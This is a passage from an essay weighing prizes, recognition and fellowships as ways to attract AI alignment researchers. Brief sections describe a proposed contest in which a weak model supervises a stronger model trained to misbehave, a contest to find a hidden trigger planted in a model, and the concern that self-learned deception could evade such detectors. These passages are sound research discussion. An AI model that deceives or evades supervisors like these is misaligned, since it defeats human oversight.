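At $570 an hour, a 2,000-hour year costs $1.14 million, so even the cheaper prize in the moderate case amounts to a very high salary. The plan to pay a thousand leading researchers for three months would cost $1 billion and buy 520,000 hours, about three times as many as that prize, if the researchers did the work. Rethink Priorities listed high salaries as a possibly better use of the money because they buy nearly full-time work.

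These figures depend mostly on two guesses. One is the fraction of one-fortieth, for which the author had no data. The other is that a purse a tenth of the size would attract nearly as many hours, which accounts for the whole drop from $5,700 to $570. If the second guess is right, it is hard to see why a funder should stop at $100 million, since a $10 million purse that still attracted 175,000 hours would cost $57 an hour. The estimate is therefore a better argument for trying a smaller prize first, and the author came to favour a purse 10 to 100 times smaller than $1 billion.

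The Millennium Prizes are also an odd example of using money to attract researchers. Seven prizes of $1 million for 7 million hours of work come to $1 an hour, and mathematicians clearly don't work on these problems for that. The author later agreed with Oliver Zhang, who had experience with AI safety contests, that much of the prizes' appeal comes from their standing among mathematicians. The author lowered the estimate of the project's value somewhat, without redoing the calculations, and thought existing contests in alignment or machine learning would have been a better starting point.

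ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge received 197 proposals. If each took 20 to 30 hours, which is what one participant spent in total, the contest drew about 4,000 to 6,000 hours of work. A prize would have to attract 30 to 45 times as much work to reach 175,000 hours. That seems possible if the prize money were several hundred times as large, but nobody knows how many suitable people there are.

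The figures in the table also assume that somebody wins. If the chance of a winner is one in ten, a $1 billion prize has an expected cost of $100 million, excluding running costs, and the price per hour falls by a factor of ten. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the number of hours hardly matters if somebody solves a problem worth $1 billion, but worried that a famous prize with no winner would harm the reputation of a young field.

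### Spending beyond the purse

Supporters of prizes often cite the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to build a spaceship for three people and fly it to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, 26 teams from seven countries competed between 1996 and 2004. XPRIZE, which ran the contest, puts the teams' combined research and development spending at more than $100 million.

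Supporters call this leverage, because the sponsor got $10 of research for every $1 of prize money. But the purse was probably not the main motive, since the teams spent an average of about $3.8 million each and an equal share of it was only $385,000. If equally good teams had wanted only the purse, they would have stopped entering or spending once the total reached about $10 million. Something else has to explain the remaining $90 million, such as fame, hopes of a space-tourism business, a love of rockets, or too much confidence in their own designs. Kay advises sponsors to consider commercial opportunities and non-monetary benefits when they set a reward.

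The contest could still have caused much of the spending by giving the teams a common target and an audience, but it is hard to know how much. XPRIZE credits the contest with starting a commercial space industry, which the same page values at both $469 billion and $496 billion, but some of the industry's companies would surely exist without it. A broader review of prizes by Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence of their effect on innovation.

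AI companies are now an extreme case of spending more than a prize is worth. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli newspaper report from December 2026, cites estimates that they are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing to solve Millennium problems, so a $1 million prize can't be their reason for trying.

An alignment prize may not attract outside money on this scale. A team that built a spaceship could hope to sell tickets, but a team with a new theory of how AI models acquire goals may have nothing to sell. If alignment needs a very large prize because its results are hard to sell, that is also a reason to expect less outside money. A prize for something that AI companies would buy, such as a better tool for monitoring their models, should attract more outside money.

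### A finish line that judges can check

Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) recommends prizes especially when the sponsor can define a clear goal but how to reach it is uncertain. Many alignment problems have no such goal, and vague rules can make even an engineering contest fail. *pulling on ai safety with money* describes an earlier XPRIZE contest whose organisers imposed new rules midway, which led many competitors to drop out. Several finalists met the objective criteria they had been given, but the judges rejected them on subjective grounds, and nobody won the grand prize.

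A prize for solving alignment would be much harder to judge. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* imagined the entrant insisting that the judges can't prove the proposal will fail, while the judges insist that the entrant can't prove it will work. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's most influential researchers, never settled their disagreement over one of Christiano's proposals. Rethink Priorities doubted that outsiders would put resources into a problem if winning depended on whether five alignment researchers liked the answer.

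A sponsor can avoid these disputes by using a test with a numerical score, but entrants may then find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For example, TruthfulQA is a set of questions that measures whether language models repeat common falsehoods. It favours questions that the model GPT-3 got wrong, so an entrant could probably have raised the score by switching to another model that was no more truthful.

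The best reply is to offer prizes for narrower problems. Delaney thinks the most promising ones are in hardware, such as a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Engineers could specify its cost and performance in detail. He also suggests a contest in which entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor for a stronger model that researchers have trained to misbehave. The supervisor would have to catch a set share of the stronger model's harmful actions using a fixed amount of computing power. In interpretability, the study of how models work internally, Dwarkesh and the trading firm Jane Street offered about $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with.

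Judging that last contest was easy because the organisers knew what they had hidden. If a model had learned to deceive people on its own, nobody would know in advance what to look for, and a method that finds planted triggers might miss the deception. The supervisor contest has the same weakness, though keeping some kinds of misbehaviour secret until the final test would reduce it. Delaney himself doesn't think anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough technical detail for this kind of prize.

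Clear targets also make failure informative. Macauley argued in *Prepared Statement by Molly Macauley at a House Science Committee Hearing* that a prize nobody wins can still show the sponsor that the technology isn't ready at that price. But if a panel rejects every essay on alignment, the fault may lie with the entrants, the question or the panel.

Computer-checked proofs make judging much easier when a sponsor can state the goal as a theorem. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib,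 certified the proof within a day, too little time for any panel to read it.

The Clay Institute has nevertheless not decided whether to pay Alpöge, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that the rules require publication in a journal, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance among mathematicians, and that only people can receive the money. The sponsor of a new prize could avoid the delay by treating the computer's check as final and deciding in advance who gets paid for a proof that an AI mostly wrote.

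A theorem about alignment would be much harder to write. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model not to deceive its users. *pulling on ai safety with money* suggests in a comment that entrants might build new models with properties that they could prove. For example, a sponsor could ask for a useful AI agent with a proof that it can never send data to an address outside an approved list. A computer could check the proof, but the agent might still lie to the people on the list. Computer-checked proofs therefore add some worthwhile targets, mostly limits on what a system can do, but human judges would still have to assess its goals.

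AI models that can prove theorems also change who is likely to win. Delaney recommends prizes when the winner is unpredictable, because otherwise a funder could pay the obvious candidate directly. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude. If the strongest unreleased models have a large advantage in proving theorems, the few companies that own them are the likely winners of a proof prize. The funder could then get its theorem without bringing anyone new into alignment research.

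## The case for recognition and prestige

Vladimir Slepnev, one of the two organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, thought recognition had drawn people to it more than money had. In the comments on the final results posted by Mowshowitz and colleagues, he wrote that the real solution was to offer more prestige, but "that's hard, unless you have a stash of it somewhere". In a broader review of prizes, Rethink Priorities similarly recommended medals and publicity over very large sums. It thought cash was worth offering only so far as it made a prize more prestigious and visible.

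The evidence behind that advice is mixed. Rethink Priorities looked at six studies of money and other rewards. Some found that money produced more innovation, while others, including a study of prizes at English agricultural shows, found medals more effective. An average over such different settings would be of little use to an alignment funder, so it matters how recognition works and who responds to it.

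### What an award adds to the cash

Frey (2006), in *Giving and Receiving Awards*, traces the demand for awards to people's desire for distinction. A winner can enjoy the distinction even if nobody else acts on it, but other people usually do. An employer with forty applicants can't read all their papers, and may not understand the ones he reads. If people who understand the papers have singled out one applicant, he has a fairly good reason to interview her that takes little time to check.

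Frey and Neckermann, two economists who studied awards in academia, think awards are valuable partly because they show research talent to outsiders in this way. They also think awards suit science better than performance pay does, because scientific tasks are usually vague. An award committee can wait to see what people produce before deciding what counts as progress.

Governments, like employers, use awards to judge ability. The UK's Global Talent visa scheme accepts any of 73 prizes as sufficient proof of it, according to Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule in *The “Missing Nobels”*. They also found that winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, are rarely among the 1% most-cited researchers in their fields, so these prizes give outsiders information that citation counts don't. Awards also affect how other scientists treat a researcher's work, though perhaps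 not much. Rethink Priorities describes a study of researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose for generous long-term funding. Papers they had written before the appointment gained citations afterwards, but the effect was small and short-lived.

The value of recognition depends on who gives the award. People trust a committee partly because a bad choice would damage its reputation, as happened to the World Wildlife Fund when its honorary president, the King of Spain, went hunting elephants. An unknown committee has little reputation to lose, so employers have less reason to rely on its judgement.

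A prize can be prestigious with very little cash if researchers trust the committee that awards it. The Fields Medal, for mathematicians under 40, comes with 15,000 Canadian dollars. Agarwal and colleagues rank it fifth in prestige among the world's scientific prizes, two places above the Abel Prize, which pays more than sixty times as much. The Fields Medal ranks higher even though their index counts prize money in a prize's favour. But mathematicians have awarded it since 1936, to no more than four people every four years, and no alignment prize can copy that history.

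### Why scarcity matters

Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, worked out what happens when contestants care about their position relative to each other. In their model, an organiser sorts the contestants into categories, such as medallists and everyone else. Each person's status is then

(number of people in lower categories) − (number of people in higher categories)

Suppose 100 people enter a contest and one wins a medal. The winner has a status of +99 and everyone else has −1. If 50 people win, they have +50 each and the others have −50 each. If all 100 win, everyone has zero. The total is zero in every case, so an organiser can't create status by handing out more medals, only move it between people.

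If 99 of the 100 people win, the formula gives each winner only +1 and the one loser −99. The gap between winning and losing is still 100, the same as with a single medal, so people might work just as hard, but to avoid embarrassment rather than to gain honour. That could motivate employees who have to take part, but it is a poor way to attract volunteers, who can avoid the embarrassment by not taking part.

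The same arithmetic roughly describes what happened to the AI Alignment Prize, if we count each entry as one contestant and treat all the winners of a round as equals.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Average award | Entries that each winner beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40 | 6 | $2,500 | 34 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $3,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $5,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $5,000 | 6 |

The average award doubled while the number of rivals a winner beat fell by more than 80%. This fits Slepnev's view that falling entries and falling prestige reinforced each other, and the entrant's view that newcomers became discouraged. When the weakest contestants leave, others become the weakest and have a reason to leave too.

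The model probably exaggerates the effect. The organisers named only the winners, so losing did little damage to anyone's public status. A prize's reputation also depends on the quality of the winning work, not only on the number of losers. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, won one of the two first prizes in the last round, and researchers who admired it would hardly have cared that only ten people entered.

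The best number of winners is less clear. Moldovanu and colleagues conclude that an organiser who wants the most effort should put exactly one person in the top category. Dividing the rest into many fine categories works best for some distributions of ability, including a bell curve, though two categories still produce at least half as much output. Two categories are best when most contestants have little ability and a few have a great deal, which is how one commenter on the AI Alignment Prize described alignment research.

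*Status classification by lottery contests* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for contests in which more effort only improves a person's odds, as buying more lottery tickets does. In these contests, the higher status categories should hold more people than the lower ones, though this may not be true if the organiser also offers cash. Expert judges disagree about alignment work often enough that the lottery model may describe alignment contests better, which would be an argument for giving several awards instead of one.

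A prize can also draw attention away from other researchers. Rethink Priorities reports that researchers working on topics close to a prizewinner's lost citations after the award, though in little-cited fields the extra attention to the winner offset the loss. Alignment is younger and smaller than most sciences, so a prize may do less harm to researchers on neighboring topics there.

### Recognition before managers and colleagues

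In Hidden Brain's *Better Than Cash*, Frey said that people who receive an award generally work better and become more engaged. But most winners were chosen because they were already doing well, so a researcher has to assign recognition at random to measure its effect.

Gallus, Jung and Lakhani (2019), in *Recognition Incentives for Internal Crowdsourcing*, did this at NASA. The agency has an internal website where staff post problems, such as how to make an astronaut's visor change its tint quickly, and anyone at NASA can suggest a solution. NASA once paid small cash prizes for the best suggestions but had to stop after the federal budget cuts of 2013. By the time of the experiment, fewer than 40% of registered users had logged in during the previous six months.

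The researchers divided 7,455 users at random into four groups, and the site's managers sent everyone an email inviting them back. One group got a plain reminder. For the others, the email also described what contributors would receive:

- an official letter to their managers, praising their leadership and other skills
- a pin and a letter of appreciation, which they could show to colleagues
- a place on an online wall of fame, with mentions in the site's bulletin and tweets

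In the following week, 3.7% of the people who got the plain reminder logged in. The promise of a letter to managers raised the odds of logging in by about 45%, which would bring the rate to roughly 5.3%, or 16 more people in every thousand. Neither kind of recognition in front of colleagues had a statistically significant effect.

Colleagues' esteem may still matter. The estimated effect of the pin was 34%, not far below that of the letter, but it varied too much for the researchers to rule out chance. Interviews suggest why it varied. An administrative worker, who described herself as at the bottom of the totem pole, was excited about pins because people in her job seldom get them. An engineer thought that if this was your top accomplishment, wearing a pin for it was "probably not a good sign". The same token can raise one person's standing and lower another's, so a certificate for entering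 an alignment contest might not appeal to an established professor.

The official letter of praise probably owed much of its success to reassuring staff that they were allowed to spend time on the website. In 53 interviews, staff explained that they had to charge every minute to a project code, and the website had no code. One described a supervisor who had disciplined somebody for spending too much time on it, and others worried that their managers would disapprove.

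Many academics have a similar problem. A young lecturer may find alignment interesting but expect her head of department to see it as a distraction from publishing in her own field. A sponsor could write to the head of department when she does well, or ask what kind of award the department would count towards promotion. The experiment is a reason to try this, but not evidence that it would work, because logging in to a website takes minutes and changing research topic takes years.

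The results also can't show whether recognition works better than money, because no group was offered cash. Gallus and colleagues didn't measure the quality of anyone's suggestions either, because hardly anybody posted on the site. Only 76 of the 7,455 users had ever produced a winning solution.

### Recognition for newcomers

An earlier experiment is more relevant to retention. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with experienced contributors to the German-language Wikipedia, which was losing many of its new editors. About 3,000 people edited an article for the first time each month. Gallus used software to remove those who had been blocked or had made only one brief visit, then checked the rest by hand for vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, which left about 370.

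She picked 150 of them at random and posted an award, a picture with a short text called the Edelweiss with Star, on their personal discussion pages. Their names also appeared on the award's official page, which was part of Wikipedia's Swiss portal and listed the respected editors behind the scheme. Over eleven months, 1,617 newcomers in the study received the award and 2,390 did not. Those who didn't receive it had probably never heard of it, so they had no reason to feel passed over.

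| Period after the award | Still active, with award | Still active, without award |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

The award raised retention in the first month by seven percentage points, a 20% increase. The gain was about three percentage points in the fourth quarter, and the difference in the fifth was small enough to be due to chance. In the first two quarters, some winners also received higher awards, which Gallus did not give at random, so the later figures may include the effect of those awards too.

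One edit was enough to count as active, but the extra activity went beyond thank-you notes. The award raised the share of people editing articles from 32% to 36%, and the share joining discussions from 13% to 19%. One recipient had planned to make only occasional corrections but was writing a first article by the time they replied.

None of the recipients received money, and all of them used pseudonyms. Employers couldn't connect the award to a person, so the career benefits that make a medal valuable to a researcher can't explain the result. Gallus suggests several other explanations, including a sense of belonging and learning that somebody had noticed their work. An alignment award could have those effects and also help with a career. However, new researchers need a salary fairly soon, unlike new Wikipedia editors, who can contribute in the evenings for years.

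The award also came as a surprise, so the experiment shows how recognition affects people who have already started, but not whether announcing an award would persuade anyone to start. For alignment, the closest equivalent would be to write to people who had produced promising first papers or losing contest entries and tell them that respected researchers had read and liked their work. This would cost very little, and a sponsor could test it by choosing recipients at random from those whose entries deserved a letter.

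Gallus thinks awards lose their value unless they are rare. About 40% of the newcomers who passed the screening won this one, but recipients had reason to think it was rarer. The message mentioned that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month. The 150 winners were fewer than 4% of that total, and neither the message nor the official page mentioned the random draw. The organisers of an alignment award would find it harder to make it seem rarer than it was, because people in a small field talk to each other.

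Gallus is also careful not to conclude too much from one surprising experiment. By her calculation, a reader who thought the effect had a 5% chance of being real should now raise that to about 51%, and one who started at 20% should raise it to 83%. A few successful replications would raise these figures a great deal.

### Co-authorship as a reward

A medal is a weak incentive for someone who doesn't expect to win it, whereas co-authorship can go to everyone who makes a useful contribution. If a doctoral student values co-authorship at $1,000 and has an 80% chance of getting it, the offer should be worth $800 to her, the same as a 10% chance of an $8,000 prize.

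BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models organised by researchers at Google, used authorship instead of prize money to attract contributors. Anyone could submit a task, and people whose tasks passed review could be listed on the paper. The collection had 204 tasks when it came out in 2022, and the paper eventually had 450 authors from 132 institutions. The number of authors is more than four times the number of entries in all four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize.

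Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions for testing AI models, rewarded contributors with both co-authorship and cash. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to a final set of 2,500 questions.

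At most 550 of those questions could have won money, so at least 78% earned their writers only authorship. About 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers after the AI models failed to answer them, and the prize money averaged $38 for each. That is low pay for an expert who has to invent a problem that no model can solve. Some contributors probably hoped for $5,000, though. Everyone was offered both rewards, so we can't tell how many would have contributed for authorship alone; BIG-bench is better evidence on that point.

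Being one of hundreds of authors on a paper has limited value as a signal. BIG-bench lists its authors alphabetically by first name, and most people who cite the paper name only Aarohi Srivastava, who comes first. An employer who sees the paper on a CV can't tell whether the applicant spent an afternoon on one task or a year running the project. In Moldovanu and colleagues' terms, all the authors are in one category, so none gains status over another by doing more. The organisers could change this by naming a small group of lead authors or publishing who did what.

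Co-authorship also suits some kinds of work much better than others. Hundreds of strangers can write test questions independently, and a reviewer can check each one separately. They could probably build a set of tests for deception in the same way. But it is hard to imagine 450 people each contributing a small piece to a theory of how AI models acquire goals. The number of authors on the two projects shows that co-authorship can bring in contributors, but neither project was mainly about alignment, and the number is not evidence that any contributor later took up alignment research.

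### Where a young field can get prestige

A sponsor can supply $1 million quickly, but a prize's prestige depends on what other people think of it. Still, the record of new prizes is more encouraging than Slepnev's remark about a stash suggests. Agarwal and colleagues screened about 2,700 scientific prizes and selected the 99 most prestigious. Half of these were less than 45 years old, and a third were first awarded after 2000. None is specifically for AI, so a distinguished prize for AI alignment would have few direct rivals. Computer science also wins few of these prizes for its size, which Agarwal and colleagues measure by the number of computer scientists at leading US universities. For every thousand of them, computer scientists worldwide receive about 1.4 prizes a year, compared with about five in physics.

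It might be expensive, though. Since 2000 the number of prizes on the list has grown by about 40%, while the cash they pay each year has doubled. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that new prizes must compete with more established ones for the public's limited attention.

Larger cash prizes seem to attract only a little more of that attention. McKinsey, a consultancy with data on 219 large prizes, found in 2009 only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and how often it appeared in Google search results. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found only a modest link between prize money and visits to a prize's Wikipedia page. Older prizes tend to pay less and be better known, which hides some of the effect of money. Among prizes of the same age, 1% more money went with 0.08% more page views and 0.18% more mentions in the news.

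At those rates, a prize with ten times the cash would have about 20% more page views and 50% more news mentions. Even these figures may overstate the effect of money, because donors may prefer to give to prizes that are already famous.

Publicity also costs money. Jim English told McKinsey that sponsors might expect a $50,000 prize to cost $60,000 or $75,000 a year to run. He thought the true cost could be $500,000 or more, depending on the field, once they had publicised the prize, found nominators and paid for administration. These figures are one person's illustration. A funder with $500,000 a year could offer nearly all of it as a prize that few people hear about, or offer $50,000 and spend the rest on building the award's prestige, and the weak correlations favour the second plan.

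A cheaper way to give an award prestige is to have respected people endorse it. Gallus did this on Wikipedia by getting respected editors to put their names to the award. In alignment, eminent judges from machine learning might satisfy the readers who wanted stronger credentials on earlier panels, and would make an award mean more to a university.

Such judges have little time. If three of them had each spent half an hour on each of the 197 proposals in ARC's contest, they would have needed almost 300 hours in total. They could reasonably read a shortlist of ten, but somebody with less prestige would then choose the shortlist, and judges from outside alignment might prefer the entries that look most like their own research.

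Established conferences already have an audience of employers and a steady supply of papers. An award for the best alignment paper at one of them wouldn't need entries, so a fall in their number couldn't weaken it. If a committee chose from 200 papers that had appeared that year, the winner would have beaten 199 others. One reader of the AI Alignment Prize's results similarly suggested that future prizes accept nominations instead of asking authors to submit their own work. Another suggested holding the contest only once every two years, which would also have gathered more work into each round.

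The drawback is that authors would have written most of those papers anyway. One commenter wanted to separate the two aims, with a conventional, prestigious prize for the field's best work and another that pays people who can't get funding elsewhere. The prestige prize would then be worthwhile only if it made the field more attractive over many years. This is a reasonable hope, since scientific topics tend to grow after somebody wins a major prize for them, but a sponsor would have to wait a long time to find out whether it had worked.

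Well-cited papers are another source of borrowed prestige. Alex Turner, who won awards in two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, said the core idea of his third-round entry came to him within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Concrete Problems*, a 2016 paper mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, described safety problems in terms familiar to people in machine learning. Turner is only one winner, but his account is consistent with Rethink Priorities' finding that mainstream topics drew more people to the Center for AI Safety's contests.

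This remedy works least well for the alignment problems that most need new researchers. Problems such as corrigibility are hard in large part because they have no agreed formulation, and a sponsor may wait years for a famous paper to define them. Meanwhile, prizes for well-defined problems would draw researchers towards the parts of the field that are already respectable.

Sponsors could also support an existing, respected award. Only three of the 99 prizes that Agarwal and colleagues selected are for early- or mid-career researchers, and many awards for young scientists have a long record of good choices but little money. Adding an alignment category to one of these would probably be quicker than founding a new prize. However, its committee would have to agree to risk its reputation on a field in which experts still disagree about which results are good.

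## The case for grants, fellowships and career pathways

Cash prizes and medals are awarded after the work is done. A newcomer to alignment must first spend months learning, often without savings, free time or a supervisor, and without knowing what the next step would be if it went well. Supporters of grants and fellowships would rather spend the money supporting people through those months.

Suppose a recent graduate needs four months to learn the subject and write something worth entering in a contest. She has $3,000 in the bank and spends $2,500 a month, so her savings would run out after about five weeks. She couldn't afford to finish, even though a one-in-four chance of a $50,000 prize is worth $12,500 on average, more than the $10,000 she would spend on living costs. A stipend of $2,500 a month would cost a funder $10,000 and let her finish.

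Vladimir Slepnev came to a similar view as he closed the AI Alignment Prize. In the comments on the final results posted by Mowshowitz and colleagues, he concluded that it was better to spend money on bringing more people into the field. He thought this probably shouldn't be a competition, because beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Another commenter already thought that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on a short project with a mentor, had been significantly more effective than the prize. Even Alex Turner, one of the winners, had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant.

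### Four programmes and their terms

MATS, an educational non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, comes close to the gradual reward Slepnev had in mind. Fellows who start in January 2027 will get $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, along with housing, meals and travel. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants succeed. A fellow who gets the longest extension will earn about $111,000 over 15 months, but MATS commits most of that only after seeing her early work.

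Each fellow also gets a mentor, usually from an AI company or a research organisation. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus help from research managers who track progress and assist with grant applications. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 38% of participants told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable part.

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose one and shape it with them over four months. Anthropic offered the May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. That is more than twice the MATS stipend, though MATS also pays for housing.

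OpenAI's fellowship is also a pilot. OpenAI closed applications on 3 May, promised decisions by 25 July and set the start for 14 September (OpenAI, 2026), so successful applicants waited more than four months from the deadline to their first payment. Fellows' computing support includes credits for the company's models, but they have no access to its internal systems.

The Alignment Project funds research projects rather than training, and many of its grantees are already eminent. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals, and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers chose 60.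 The fund's £27 million also has to cover later grants, so the 60 projects received at most £450,000 each on average.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | Applicants and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 months more | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work | About 2,200 applicants and 120 places in summer 2026 |
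| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in mid-2026 | About $15,000 a month | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | A monthly stipend | Credits for OpenAI's models | First cohort |
| Alignment Project | Set in each project's plan | A project budget | Part of the budget | Over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, 60 grants |

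About one applicant in 18 got into MATS that summer, and about one in 13 won an Alignment Project grant. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the literature on hiring in the field, puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3%. Many people want a paid route into alignment, but it is hard to say how many because someone who applies to five programmes is counted five times. People who seek out a fellowship also differ from people who are busy with something else. In an experiment at a hospital, for instance, an offer of project funding drew few entrants.

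### What becomes of the alumni

MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications in four years. About 10% of its 631 alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These are impressive figures for a 12-week programme. About a year earlier, 80% of those who had finished before 2025 were still in the field. The share may have fallen only because recent alumni are still looking for work, or work may have become harder to find.

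Anthropic's figures have fallen as well. In an earlier posting, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. In its latest announcement, it says that over 65% have published work and over 35% have joined the company to work on safety. The two sets aren't quite comparable, since a fellow can write a paper without publishing it or turn down an offer. A fast-growing programme also has many recent fellows whose papers are still in progress.

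None of this shows how much of the work would have happened anyway. When MATS asked its alumni, 78% of those who answered said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Another 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo would not exist without MATS. If he is right, helping to create Apollo might matter more than dozens of papers.

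In a later survey about what had helped them, 32 of the 123 alumni who responded mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to an analysis of MATS outcomes. The analysis treats these results as an upper bound on the programme's effect because successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys. A contest can also strengthen a winner's résumé, but a judge who has only read an entry once would not normally act as a referee for its author.

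AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme in which small teams work on a project for a few weeks, hired an outside group, Arb Research, to estimate its effect. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps and found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety. Only 21 of those 48 had published nothing on the subject before the camp and something unrelated to their camp project afterwards. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 people whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

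Arb's final estimate was that 5–10% of the camp's participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. Its survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but the share falls to 4 in 249 (1.6%) if none of the people who didn't respond changed course. Arb disclosed that two of its directors had attended the camp and that one of them had entered the field because of it. Its estimate was still far lower than the figures programmes usually advertise.

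### How selection flatters a programme

Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) examined what 17 programmes had published about themselves. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, was struck that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the programme.

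A hypothetical fellowship shows how large the resulting error could be. A thousand people apply, and the fellowship admits the hundred with the highest scores. Eighteen months later, someone counts how many of the admitted applicants and how many of the rejected ones work in AI safety.

| Group | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|
| The 100 fellows | 75% |
| The same 100 people, if the fellowship had not existed | 60% |
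| All 900 rejected applicants | 20% |
| The 50 fellows with the lowest scores | 65% |
| The 50 rejected applicants with the highest scores | 45% |

The fellowship would advertise that 75% of its fellows now work in the field. Its real effect is only 15 percentage points, because 60% would have been there anyway, but nobody can observe that 60%. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants gives a gap of 55 points, most of which existed before the fellowship began. If each place costs $40,000, the funder pays about $53,000 for each fellow now in the field, but about $267,000 for each one who would not otherwise be there.

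The last two rows come much closer. An applicant who scored 71 is probably no better than one who scored 69, so if the cut-off was 70, the difference in what happens to them is mostly due to the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up where most applicants now work, so Thomas-Walters thinks a programme could do the study on past cohorts without disrupting current ones.

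With 50 people on each side, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 19 points either way. Pooling data from ten programmes of this size would reduce it to about 6. The gap also measures the effect only on fellows who barely got in. In the example, the fellowship raises their chances by 20 points but raises those of the strongest fellows by 10.

One commenter who had selected people for ML4Good, another training programme, objected that the top three participants in a group of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, since a small change in an exceptional researcher's career might be worth more than a large change in an average researcher's. ML4Good published its own impact assessment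 after reading the audit, and aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, answered that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers quickly, and that few of them would choose a fellowship if they could get a full-time job at once. He opposed choosing fellows at random because the mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best applicants. He also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had studied MATS in detail without publishing the results. Kidd's points are fair objections to a randomised trial, but the comparison at the cut-off needs no random choices and could directly measure how quickly each group finds a first job.

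Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whom employers would otherwise have hired. If a fellow gets a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, the field has gained nobody. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied.

### Fellowships in other sciences

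Medical research funders have decades of applicant records, so researchers there can make comparisons that alignment lacks. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) studied people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1996 and 2008. Winning one raised the chance of later receiving an NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning a major grant as an independent researcher by 2.6 to 4.6 points.

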